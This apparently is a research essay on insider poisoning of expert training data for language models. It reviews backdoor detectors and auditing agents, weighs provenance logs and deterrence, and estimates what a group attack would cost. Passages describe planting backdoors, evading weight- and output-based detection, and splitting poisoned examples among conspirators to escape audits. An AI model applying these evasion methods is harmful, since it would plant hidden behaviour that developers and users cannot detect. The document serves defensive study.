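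Most of these filters decide whether to keep or remove each example individually, and a professional's poisoned example may be harmless on its own. An emergency answer that leaves out chest compressions looks like a mistake until someone notices that the omission occurs mostly in answers that contain a certain phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in 40 of 10,000 answers, and 38 of those 40 omit compressions, compared with 2% of the rest. At that 2% rate, only about one of the 40 would omit them. A program could find this pattern by checking every phrase in the data, but only if someone had already recorded which answers left compressions out.

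Checking one contributor's batch separately can also miss backdoors that become active only after the developer adds clean data for the same task.

An AI agent that can examine both the data and the resulting model does better. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave such an agent a fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, question both models, write programs and run tests with harmful requests before rating the risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each.

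With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless audits, the agent caught 23.1% of the attacks when it could only view the data, 1.4% when it could only question the models, and 56.2% with all its tools. It used the data to decide what to ask the models. In one case, it learned a secret code from the examples, asked the fine-tuned model in that code how to make a bomb, and got an answer.

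These rates are rough, because 1% of the harmless audits is a single audit. The fully equipped agent caught only 6.2% of the attacks when the threshold was strict enough to flag none of the harmless audits. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better. The attacks came from customers who had uploaded their own datasets, and in most attacks the harmful pattern ran through much of the data. A contributor's examples would instead be a small part of a training mixture.

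Even a 1% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one batch in 1,000 is poisoned, an auditor with a 56% detection rate would raise about 18 false alarms for every poisoned batch it caught. The developer could investigate every alarm, since about ten per 1,000 batches is manageable, but it could not accuse anyone based on an alarm alone.

### Inspecting the trained model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme into hidden behaviours in AI models, concludes that these behaviours are still difficult to detect and remove. It recommends defences at every stage of the supply chain.

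*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, they may reproduce pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out recurring fragments and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact one.

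Microsoft's backdoor scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It would probably work less well on a model that subtly changes its medical advice, because the answer would differ each time.

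The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Developers also have the original model, so they can examine what fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the original model's internal numbers from the fine-tuned model's and translated the largest differences into words. In 11 of 12 tests, their best method put a word describing the planted behaviour among its first ten. They knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognise it in many lists of unrelated words. In *A Backdoor Trigger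 Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a similar method identified part of the trigger for all 14 backdoors in two small models.

Both studies also found ways to defeat the detection methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from comparisons of the models' outputs by penalising the model during training for any sign of the planted behaviour on ordinary text. Rearranging the model's internal numbers hid backdoors from comparisons of those numbers. No single detection method withstood both techniques. In the other study, the check's success fell to 0 of 2 when an attacker trained the model specifically to evade it.

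All of these evasions require control of the training process, which a contributor does not have. A dishonest doctor can only submit examples, so the developer should have a better chance of detecting her backdoor than one planted by someone who releases a poisoned model. However, these researchers planted backdoors in models that had received little other fine-tuning. A commercial model learns thousands of legitimate things from the same data, and the word that gives away a backdoor would have to stand out among them.

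Noticing that something is wrong with a model is much easier than finding the trigger for its backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* and found that many had odd side effects, such as shifts of up to ten percentage points on a test of truthfulness. The researchers assumed that the defender knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, but a standard method of searching for prompts that produce that behaviour still never recovered the trigger. It kept finding other phrases that happened to work. Their best method succeeded 42% of the time.

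They argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't detect a well-made backdoor, because a normal model contains countless harmless rules of the same form, such as replying in Spanish when asked to. They also assume that the defender can't see the training data, since an attacker could have deleted the evidence. That assumption fits a downloaded model better than an insider attack, because a contributor can't delete examples from the developer's copy. The developer could therefore search the data for any suspicious word that turns up in the model.

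Investigating agents can combine such clues, and *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour on which to test these agents. The most successful agents used tools that questioned the model without looking inside it. Some tools produced correct guesses about the hidden behaviour, but the agents failed to use them effectively. Questioning is weaker against backdoors. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in every audit of the openly biased models, but did much worse when the bias depended on a trigger missing from the questions.

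## Whether records of who did what deter fraud

Developers would have fewer attacks to detect if contributors thought sabotage was too risky to try. Data vendors already record some of what their contributors do, and fuller records would make a saboteur easier to identify. But a record can deter only people who know it exists and believe somebody will act on it. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who write training data, so the best evidence comes from figure skating and hospitals.

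### Skating scores without names

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge admitted that she had inflated a Russian pair's marks under pressure from her federation, in exchange for Russian support in the ice dance. She later withdrew the admission, as Liu and Shen (2026) recount in *Taste or Strategy?*. The International Skating Union (ISU), which runs the sport, overhauled its scoring and stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. It reasoned that a national federation could put less pressure on a judge whose marks it could not identify. Judges who traded votes would also find it harder to check that their partners had kept the deal.

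The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking on the judges. When scores are published with judges' names, a researcher can compare a judge's mark for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. The reform made this impossible, so *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) measured how much higher skaters scored when a judge from their own country sat on the panel, before and after the change. This advantage includes both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from colleagues. It was about 20% larger after the reform, as Zitzewitz (2014) explained in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*.

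Anonymity may not have caused the increase, because the ISU changed several things at once. Judges had previously given two marks on a scale from 0 to 6. Under the new system, they marked every jump, spin and step sequence separately, along with five artistic components, which gave a biased judge many more marks to inflate slightly. No group of competitions adopted the new scoring but kept naming the judges, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

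Comparing skaters who have a compatriot on the panel with skaters who don't can also mislead, since a federation may be keener to send a judge when its skaters are in good form. Liu and Shen had this problem with later data when they tested whether judges favour the compatriots of other judges on the panel, as vote traders would. Once they allowed for each skater's past results, choreographer and music, the apparent bonus halved and was no longer statistically significant. The same problem would have affected Zitzewitz's figures both before and after the reform, so it could explain the increase only if it had worsened. His study is good evidence that anonymity failed to reduce favouritism, but weaker evidence that anonymity increased it.

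Whether a record deters fraud also depends on who can read it. Zitzewitz contrasts skating with ski jumping, where officials choose the Olympic judges centrally and biased judges were less likely to be selected. In skating, national federations chose the judges, and biased ones were more likely to be selected. A federation that can see its judges' marks can use them to reward bias in its favor, as easily as an honest regulator can use them to punish it. The sponsor of a group of saboteurs could similarly use a vendor's log to confirm that one member had planted an example and another had approved it. A vendor should therefore not let contributors see who reviewed their work.

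### Ten seasons of named scores

In 2016 the members of the International Skating Union (ISU) voted to abolish anonymous judging, according to the magazine International Figure Skating. Around the Rings (2021) reported that an earlier proposal by the United States, Greece and Russia had failed despite winning a majority of the votes. The ISU said that naming judges made it possible to trace "any bias".

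Outsiders used the names before the ISU did. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* analysed more than 1,600 performances from the first season and a half of named scores. Judges gave their compatriots an average of 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did. Of more than 200 judges, 27 favoured their compatriots so consistently that the odds of this happening by chance were below one in 100,000 for each. Sixteen of the 27 were about to judge at the 2018 Olympics.

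The ISU's own screening program examined one performance at a time and flagged only marks far from the panel's average. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the program from public documents and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements. It would almost never have flagged a judge who added a modest bonus every time. In the previous ten years, the ISU had not publicly imposed a serious penalty on anyone for favouring compatriots. So although the judges worked under their own names, they had little reason to expect to be caught or punished.

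That changed after the 2018 Games, when the ISU suspended two Chinese judges, Chen Weiguang for two years and Huang Feng for one, according to NBC Sports' *Chinese figure skating judges banned for biased Olympic scoring*. Both were among the 16 judges BuzzFeed News had identified before the Games. Around the Rings reported that the disciplinary commission relied only on the judges' scores, without testimony or video. The commission could hardly have judged the cases this way without knowing which scores each judge gave.

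Liu and Shen tracked favouritism over the first ten seasons of named scores, covering 172 competitions and 620 judges. They compared each judge's mark for a compatriot with the rest of the panel's marks for the same performance. The table shows the average bonus as a percentage of roughly the season's best score in the same event. It omits the 2020/21 season, when the pandemic cancelled most competitions.

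| Seasons | Bonus for compatriots | What changed at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17–2017/18 | 2.43% | The ISU named judges again |
| 2018/19–2019/20 | 1.92% | Two suspensions, compulsory reports of suspected bias, and a wider scale for marking elements |
| 2021/22–2025/26 | 1.44% | Closer comparison of each judge's totals, and a suspension for bias at the 2021 World Championships |

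The bonus fell from about 4.9 points to 2.9 in an event where the best score is 200. It was highest when the ISU published judges' names but rarely acted on them, and it fell when the ISU began to review and suspend judges. The first fall coincided with a change to the marking scale, which might account for part of it. The second fall, in 2021/22, is better evidence that enforcement worked, because the scale stayed the same. But Liu and Shen had no comparison group of judges who were not subject to the reviews. They also could not measure the effect of naming judges by itself, because nobody can calculate the same bonus for the years when judges were anonymous.

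Enforcement should mainly affect deliberate favouritism, and Liu and Shen estimated how much of the bonus was deliberate. In competitions where skaters drew lots for the starting order, compatriots who started first received a bonus of 1.99%, compared with 1.29% for those who started last. A random draw doesn't change a judge's taste in skating, but a judge who wants to improve a compatriot's placing knows less about the scores to beat when the compatriot skates early, and may add more to be safe. Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the average bonus comes from something other than taste and familiarity.

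Publishing judges' names may also have had an unwelcome effect. Between 2018 and 2022, judges gave skaters from their own country a larger bonus in the second half of a competition when more of the rivals still to skate had compatriots on the panel. Liu and Shen also found this effect when they weighted those compatriot judges by their bias in earlier seasons. Judges could look up their colleagues' records, so they may have been matching the favouritism they expected from them. The effect was not statistically significant after 2022.

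Judges' names have been attached to their scores for ten years, but home-country favouritism has not ended. At the 2026 Olympics, 30 of the 36 judges in the short programmes scored their own country's skaters more favourably, according to Lev Akabas of Sportico. If each judge had been equally likely to score them more or less favourably, 30 or more judges would have favoured their own skaters about once in 29,000 tries. At the ISU's congress in June 2026, an outside company presented its data-driven analysis of judges' performance, which suggests that the ISU is still looking for better ways to use its records.

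### A warning e-mail to hospital staff

Hospitals log who opens each patient's electronic record, and staff may open only those they need for their work. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested what happens when a hospital tells employees it has noticed a breach. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for looking at records without authority. The hospital picked 219 of them at random and e-mailed each one the same night, but sent nothing to the other 225. The e-mail said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a violation of privacy.

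| | Employees | Looked again without authority | Repeat breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned by e-mail | 219 | 4 (2%) | 4 |
| Flagged but not warned | 225 | 90 (40%) | 326 |

The hospital had logged and flagged the first breach in both groups, so the difference came from the e-mail. When nobody followed up on the logged breach, two in five people repeated the offence, on average more than three times each. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the e-mail deterred repeat breaches without a penalty, although employees who received it could reasonably have feared one. The trial cannot separate the effect of that fear from the effect of being reminded of the rule.

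The trial also provides little evidence about first offences, because everyone in it had already broken the rule. Other employees may have stayed out of records because they knew about the log. The journal labelled the trial nonrandomised, although the methods section describes random selection. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and so had an interest in the result. The gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one hospital.

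Nearly all the repeat breaches involved the same patient as before, which suggests curiosity about a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague. A contributor who secretly uses a chatbot is similar, with a small temptation and a job to protect. A message sent promptly might well stop most of these contributors. But a saboteur could benefit from the same message by learning which example had aroused suspicion. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects have instructions never to tell contributors how they were detected, for much the same reason.

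A warning also deters less when the temptation is large. Huang received a letter of warning in January 2018 about his marks at an earlier event, and he favoured a Chinese pair at the Olympics the following month.

### What a provenance log contains

A provenance log for training data would record more than a hospital's access log. Several people may work on the same example, so each action would get its own entry.

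| What the log records | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the example's text | Whether anybody changed the text later |
| Contributor's account, device and time | What else came from the same account or machine |
| Version of the project's instructions | Whether the instructions caused the error |
| Every edit and who made it | Whether the error was in the original or came in later |
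| Reviewer, decision and time spent | What else the same person approved |
| How the reviewer got the task | Whether chance, the reviewer or a manager made the match |
| Batches and training runs | Which models learned from the example |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the program uses a good hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to alter a text while keeping its hash.

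A digital signature connects the hash to an account. Each contributor has a secret key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the physician signs her emergency answer and a manager then deletes the line about chest compressions, the signature no longer matches the text. The manager would have to sign the new version, and the log would record the deletion under the manager's account.

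Somebody with control of the database could still try to remove an entry or change its date. To expose this, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*. Changing entry 40 in a log of 10,000 changes *h*₄₀ and therefore the 9,960 hashes after it. A dishonest administrator could recalculate them all, which takes a computer less than a second. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the administrator's control has a copy of a recent hash. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) suggests publishing the hash on a public blockchain, so that the log's operator needs to reveal only one hash and can keep the log private. A vendor could do much the same by sending its customer the latest hash every evening.

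*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned audio data, applies a related method to the finished dataset. A program hashes each example with its label, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one code is left for the whole dataset. Changing any label changes the code. The training program recalculates the code before it loads any data and stops if it differs from the signed one. A customer needs only about 17 other hashes to check a single example in a dataset of 100,000.

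Official guidance recommends most of these measures. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for a signed provenance database to which people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. It asks whoever revises data to sign the revision, and it explicitly includes data for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. The guidance also tells customers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, though a vendor could honestly sign one for a poisoned dataset if it had not noticed the poison.

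Later experiments cast doubt on the NSA's advice to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Adding clean data made little difference to many backdoors and strengthened some.

Outsiders know only part of what vendors record. Outlier collects enough identity and device data to investigate an account, but that doesn't show whether a vendor can link every example it delivers to an author and a reviewer, or whether the developer ever receives that information.

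### From a bad answer back to a contributor

Suppose users report that a model sometimes leaves chest compressions out of its emergency advice. The log can't help until the developer knows which training examples are responsible. Training uses every example to adjust the same set of numbers, without recording which examples led to which answers. Existing methods can only estimate which examples influenced an answer. *DebugLM* (2026) proposes training the model to associate its behaviour with tags for different parts of the data, so that its output can identify the source. That might narrow the search to one vendor or project.

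The developer could also search the training data for emergency answers that omit compressions and look for a phrase they share. If this turns up 38 suspicious examples, the developer can use the log to find out who wrote them in seconds. Without the log, the developer would have to ask the vendor, which might have to ask a subcontractor.

If the search finds nothing, a developer with a log could look for the culprit by retraining. It would leave out half of the 300 contributors, train again and test whether the fault remained. By halving the suspects each time, it could find a lone saboteur in about nine rounds. This test would be unreliable against a group. Suppose four conspirators have each planted 30 examples and the backdoor needs about 90. If two of them fall in each half, the fault disappears whichever half the developer leaves out, so it can't rule out either half. The developer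 must also know how to trigger the fault, or it can't tell whether retraining has removed it.

Once the developer has a suspect, it has to decide how much data to remove. If each of the 300 people wrote 500 examples and reviewed 500, the physician's own examples make up 0.3% of the data. Removing everything she approved as well raises the total removed to about 0.7%. Suspecting everyone whose work she approved would be a mistake, because under random assignment that would include about 243 of her 299 colleagues. Repeated approvals between the same two people are a much better reason to widen the search.

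Deleting the examples leaves the trained model unchanged. To remove their effect reliably, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned from them, then repeat the fine-tuning and every later stage without them. That takes far less time and computing power than training from the beginning, but the faulty model may already have users. If the developer has identified the trigger, it could instead train the existing model on correct answers that contain it, though corrective training only weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

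A customer might also want evidence that the developer left the data out. Most systems for checking training data can confirm only that a model used a given example. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that can also give evidence that the model did not use it. It notes that stricter mathematical proofs of how a model was trained take a lot of computation, and that some work only for tiny models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

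### What a log cannot establish

Hashes and signatures protect an example from the moment somebody signs it. They would have exposed anyone who altered Scale AI's editable project files. A log kept on a separate system would have made it harder to falsify file times, as ByteDance's former intern allegedly did. But a dishonest physician poisons her answer before she signs it, so the signature is genuine, every hash matches, and the training program accepts the file. The NSA's guidance quotes a similar warning that content credentials, which record where a media file came from and who has edited it, don't let a user determine whether the content is true.

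A log also can't establish intent. Even if a doctor's omissions coincide with an odd phrase too often to be chance, she might have followed a bad instruction or copied a template from a colleague. An investigator would need the version of the instructions she saw and her account of what happened.

A signature shows that somebody used the account's key, but it doesn't prove who used it. A person who rents out an account can hand over the key with the password. Device records have the same weakness.

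In the log, a colluding reviewer would also look just like a careless one. Suppose honest reviewers miss 30% of poisoned examples of a certain kind. A reviewer who approved three out of three has a decent defence, because an honest reviewer would do the same 2.7% of the time, and a large project has many reviewers. For ten out of ten, the probability falls to about one in 170,000. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, but ten copies of one subtle mistake could fool an honest reviewer all ten times. Before concluding that the reviewer colluded, the vendor should give the same examples to other specialists and see how many they catch.

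### When the risk outweighs the gain

A simple condition summarises when records should deter someone. Let *G* be what a contributor gains from an attack that nobody traces, *S* the loss if the vendor catches them, and *p* the chance of that happening. The attack is a bad bet if

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *S*).

Suppose someone offers a contributor $5,000 to plant a set of examples, and the contributor would lose $20,000 if caught, which is 20 weeks' pay at $50 an hour and 20 hours a week. The chance of getting caught must exceed 5,000/25,000, or 20%, to deter the contributor. This threshold depends heavily on how much the person has to lose. The losses in the table are invented.

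| Attacker | Gain | Loss if caught | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who would lose the job | $5,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Stranger using a rented account | $5,000 | $500 | 91% |
| Physician who would lose a medical licence | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| The same physician with a larger bribe | $100,000 | $500,000 | 17% |
| Someone with nothing to lose | $5,000 | $0 | No value below 100% is enough |

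Credentialed experts who work under their own names should be among the easiest people to deter, provided vendors would report them and licensing boards would act. Working through a rented account removes most of that deterrent.

The chance of getting caught, *p*, is the product of three chances: that somebody notices the problem, that the vendor identifies the right person, and that it then acts. Suppose somebody notices 10% of the time, poor records let the vendor identify the culprit in 30% of those cases, and it acts in 80% of the cases it solves. Then *p* is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 2.4%. A good log that raises identification to 90% triples this to 7.2%, still far below 20%. Even perfect records and certain punishment could not raise *p* above the 10% chance that somebody notices. At that level, the loss would have to exceed $45,000 to deter the contributor in the example.

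Contributors act on what they believe *p* to be, and they may be wrong. The hospital told people by e-mail that its monitoring worked, but the e-mail did not improve the monitoring itself. The skating judges before 2018 knew their names were public and had seen almost nobody punished. The colluding reviewers at Frontiers knew the journal would print their names. A vendor that wants its log to deter people should tell contributors that the log exists and publicise the cases it solves, without explaining exactly how it solved them.

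Working as a group lowers each member's risk. If every poisoned example has a 0.25% chance of leading the vendor to its author, a person who plants 100 faces a 22% chance of getting caught. If five people plant 20 each, each person's chance is about 5%, well below the threshold if the sponsor pays $5,000 per person. The chance that the vendor catches at least one of the five is still 22%. The vendor could therefore restore much of the deterrent if it could use the log to trace one conspirator to the rest, or if it offered leniency to the first who confesses.

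A vendor could also raise *S* by withholding part of everyone's pay until the developer has tested the model, or by sharing offenders' names with its competitors. But heavier penalties also fall on people the vendor wrongly accuses, and Scale AI's lists included contributors it had "mistakenly banned". If a vendor wrongly accused 1% of 300 people, three honest experts would lose their income, and perhaps the chance to work elsewhere in the industry.

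The condition also assumes that a saboteur who gets caught gains nothing. But if the vendor finds out only after the sponsor has paid, or after the developer has released the poisoned model, the saboteur keeps the gain even if caught. The attack then loses on average only if *pS* > *G*, which raises the threshold in the first example from 20% to 25%. Slow investigations make late discovery more likely. The journal and conference cases often took years, and a contributor may have left the vendor long before an investigation ends.

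For a saboteur with nothing to lose, *S* is zero, and the condition becomes 0 > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is false for any positive gain. Such a person might be about to leave the profession, live where the vendor can't sue, or have a sponsor who has promised to cover any losses. Someone who objects to AI on principle might welcome the publicity, which would make *S* negative. Even a complete log would not deter these people. The vendor would have to make the attack itself likely to fail, by limiting how many examples each person can supply on one subject and choosing their reviewers at random.

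## An estimate of how vulnerable expert data is

An attack on expert data can fail because it takes too much work, the vendor's checks catch it, or the model doesn't learn the planted behaviour. Whether anybody will try is a separate and harder question. The table lists the inputs for a rough estimate. Measured inputs come from records of expert AI data, borrowed ones come from another setting, and assumed ones are guesses.

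| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples the attacker wants in the data | 250 for a crude behaviour, 1,000 for a precise one | Borrowed from laboratory experiments |
| Time to produce one example | 3 hours | Assumed, within a measured range |
| Contributor's working week | 10 to 40 hours | Measured |
| Share of finished examples that somebody audits | 5% | Assumed |
| Chance that an auditor spots a poisoned example | 20% | Borrowed from journal peer review |
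| Honest examples in which an auditor finds a problem | 10% | Measured on one small dataset |
| Contributors willing to cheat | 0.25% | Borrowed from journal editors |

Souly and colleagues usually needed 100 examples or fewer to plant crude backdoors through fine-tuning. An attacker who can't test the result would therefore have some margin by aiming for 250, their figure for pretraining. The 1,000 figure from Pallakonda and colleagues leaves no margin, because many of their runs near that number failed.

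### The labour

Published times per example differ more than tenfold, partly because they measure different things. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark written by experts from Mercor's marketplace, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch in an average of 1.37 hours. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) reports an estimated average of 2.7 hours per task, ranging from half an hour to 20 hours. Both figures exclude the time spent writing the task and its rubric. Contributors to *ProfBench* (2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included inventing the question, writing 15 to 60 criteria and judging models' answers. One legal rubric in *ExpertLongBench* (2025) took more than ten hours by itself.

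Three hours is a little below the 3.5-hour limit that the retail specialist in The Verge's investigation eventually had to meet, according to the Chinese version on 凤凰网.

| Hours per example | 250 examples | 1,000 examples | Time for ten full-time people to produce 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 343 hours | 1,370 hours | Under 1 week |
| 3 | 750 hours | 3,000 hours | About 2 weeks |
| 15 | 3,750 hours | 15,000 hours | About 9 weeks |

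Fortune (2026) reports that some Mercor contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months. Ten people working ten hours a week would need seven and a half weeks to produce 250 examples at three hours each. One person working full time would need 19 weeks for 250 examples and 75 weeks for 1,000, which is longer than most projects are likely to last.

At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, the vendor would also pay the attackers $37,500 for the 250 poisoned examples, so a sponsor would have to pay only for the bribes. Some specialists earn far more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, puts Mercor's payments to contractors at more than $2 million a day. The attackers' $37,500 would be less than 2% of one day's payments, so nobody would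 notice the attack from its cost.

Getting enough suitable tasks may be harder than finding the time. The 256 experts behind *APEX-Agents* produced about 480 tasks, fewer than two each, though they also reviewed tasks and built the simulated workplaces where the tasks take place. *ProfBench* allowed each person at most five tasks, and *Xpertbench* (2026) allowed three. The organisers set these caps for variety, but the caps would also obstruct an attack. Ten conspirators could contribute at most 50 examples under *ProfBench*'s cap and 30 under *Xpertbench*'s. Contributing 250 would take 50 people under *ProfBench*'s cap and 84 under *Xpertbench*'s.

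These projects all produced benchmarks, and people who work full time on commercial training data for weeks must produce more than five examples each. Some training sets are small, however. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Surge AI's experts wrote, with only 1,000 prompts and 10 to 40 criteria for each. Training on it raised a small model's average score on unseen tasks by 15.5 percentage points. In a set that size, 250 poisoned examples would be a quarter of the data and hard to hide. Thirty would be 3%, and Souly and colleagues' equation suggests that about 30 poisoned written answers among 1,000 could plant a crude backdoor, though there is no such equation for rubrics.

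### What gets past the checks

For Surge AI's training set, a second expert independently reviewed every prompt, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. If a reviewer catches 20% of poisoned examples, the group has to submit about 313 to get 250 through, which adds roughly 190 hours of work. The rejections would not necessarily look suspicious, since *ProfBench*'s reviewers marked 41.4% of expert-written criteria as needing improvement.

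The 20% comes from *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, which cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A paid reviewer with a checklist might catch more than that. But authors mostly leave out such details by accident, and reviewers might catch a much smaller share of errors that an expert has tried to hide.

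Suppose the vendor or developer then audits 5% of the delivered examples, and auditors also spot 20% of the poisoned ones they read. Each poisoned example has a 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag among 250 is

1 − 0.99^250 = 92%.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average number of flags is only 2.5. The table shows how the results change with the auditors' skill. The last column is for one member of a group of ten, each of whom contributed 25 of the 250 examples.

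| Chance of spotting a poisoned example | Average flags | At least one flag | At least two flags | A given member is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.8 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 59% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 71% | 36% | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 22% | 3% | 2% |

If auditors correct only the examples they flag, they do little to stop the attack, because about 247 poisoned examples remain. Even if they read every example and spotted 20% of the poisoned ones, they would remove 50 and leave 200, which is still enough for a crude backdoor. The attack fails only if somebody notices what the flagged examples have in common and searches the rest of the data for it.

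Honest mistakes make the connection hard to see. *APEX-Agents* reports minor problems in 10% of the tasks that experts redid. If auditors read 500 examples from a batch of 10,000 and find problems in honest work at that rate, they will flag about 49 honest examples along with the two or three poisoned ones. Counting flags by contributor barely helps, because if 300 people wrote the batch, an honest contributor would average 0.17 flags and a member of the group 0.29.

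Splitting the work therefore protects the group. If one person wrote all 250 poisoned examples, there would be a 71% chance that at least two were flagged. With ten authors, the chance that at least one of them has two or more poisoned examples flagged is 23%. A vendor that compared flagged examples by content, regardless of author, would again have a 71% chance of having at least two poisoned examples to compare.

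Some projects already do part of this. When the *APEX-Agents* team found a problem in one task, they applied the fix to the rest of the dataset. For the benchmark in *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. Reviewers gave reasons for their decisions, and the project kept their edits linked to the tasks and criteria. A vendor with similar records could compare the 60 or so poisoned examples that its ordinary reviewers had rejected, instead of relying on two or three flags from an audit.

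Linking evidence by person works better against people who do nearly everything badly than against those who sabotage a single subject. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that several prolific crowd workers were labelling texts without reading them, even though they had passed the usual entry requirements, including an approval rate of at least 98%. The researchers compared each worker's answers with the majority view of seven others on the same text, and removed the work of anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time. A saboteur who answered honestly on all but one subject would pass that test easily.

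Auditing more examples takes a lot of time. *QUEST* (2026) describes an audit of machine-generated training data in which the auditors inspected 100 examples of each of two types, and one complex example could take over an hour. At an hour each, auditing 5% of 100,000 examples would take 5,000 hours, more than six times the labour of the attack.

A dishonest project manager might leave nothing for an audit to find. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated a manager who decides which people rate which items. The manager uses past ratings to predict who will score each item high or low, then assigns people accordingly. Every rating is honest, and each person's workload and the number of raters per item stay the same.

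In a test on video clips, this raised a model's predictions of how hazardous a scene looked by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, or lowered them by 3.5. In four versions of a test on chatbot answers, the share that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage points, although one of the smaller increases could have been due to chance. The method shifts a model's general judgement and has not been shown to plant a backdoor. In the video test, Liu and colleagues reduced the manager's influence by fixing some of the assignments in advance with a rule that ignored past ratings.

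### Whether anyone would try

Richardson and colleagues flagged 0.25% of PLOS ONE editors, which is the figure used in the first table. They also cite a 2002 survey of US-funded scientists in which 0.2% of mid-career researchers and 0.5% of early-career ones admitted falsifying data in the previous three years. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune. If 0.25% of them were willing to cheat in a comparable way, that would be 75 people.

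Undetected fraud could make this figure too low. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 34% of 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers. Such sharing implies that the studies didn't happen as described. In another survey they cite, 46.7% of medical residents in southwest China admitted buying or selling papers, writing them for others or having others write theirs. *Organisational scale and fraud volatility* notes that official reports on fraud in other workplaces consistently describe detected cases as a small fraction of the total.

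On the other hand, most of these people cheated to help their careers, and poisoning a model helps nobody's career. The PLOS ONE figure also covers about 17 years of editing, whereas a data project may last weeks. If one in 100 of the 75 would poison a model, the expected number of saboteurs is 0.75, and the chance of at least one is 53%. If the proportion is one in 10,000, the chance is below 1%. Both proportions are guesses. The difference in motive probably matters more than the undetected fraud. Even if journals had missed nine out of ten cheats, correcting for that would raise the estimate only tenfold, while assuming that one cheat in 100 would poison a model lowers it a hundredfold.

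The share of individuals willing to join an attack is a poor guide to the risk of a group attack. If 0.25% of contributors were willing and the vendor hired at random, the chance of finding ten of them on the same 300-person project would be less than one in 100 million. A group that size would have to form through recruitment, either by its own members or by somebody else.

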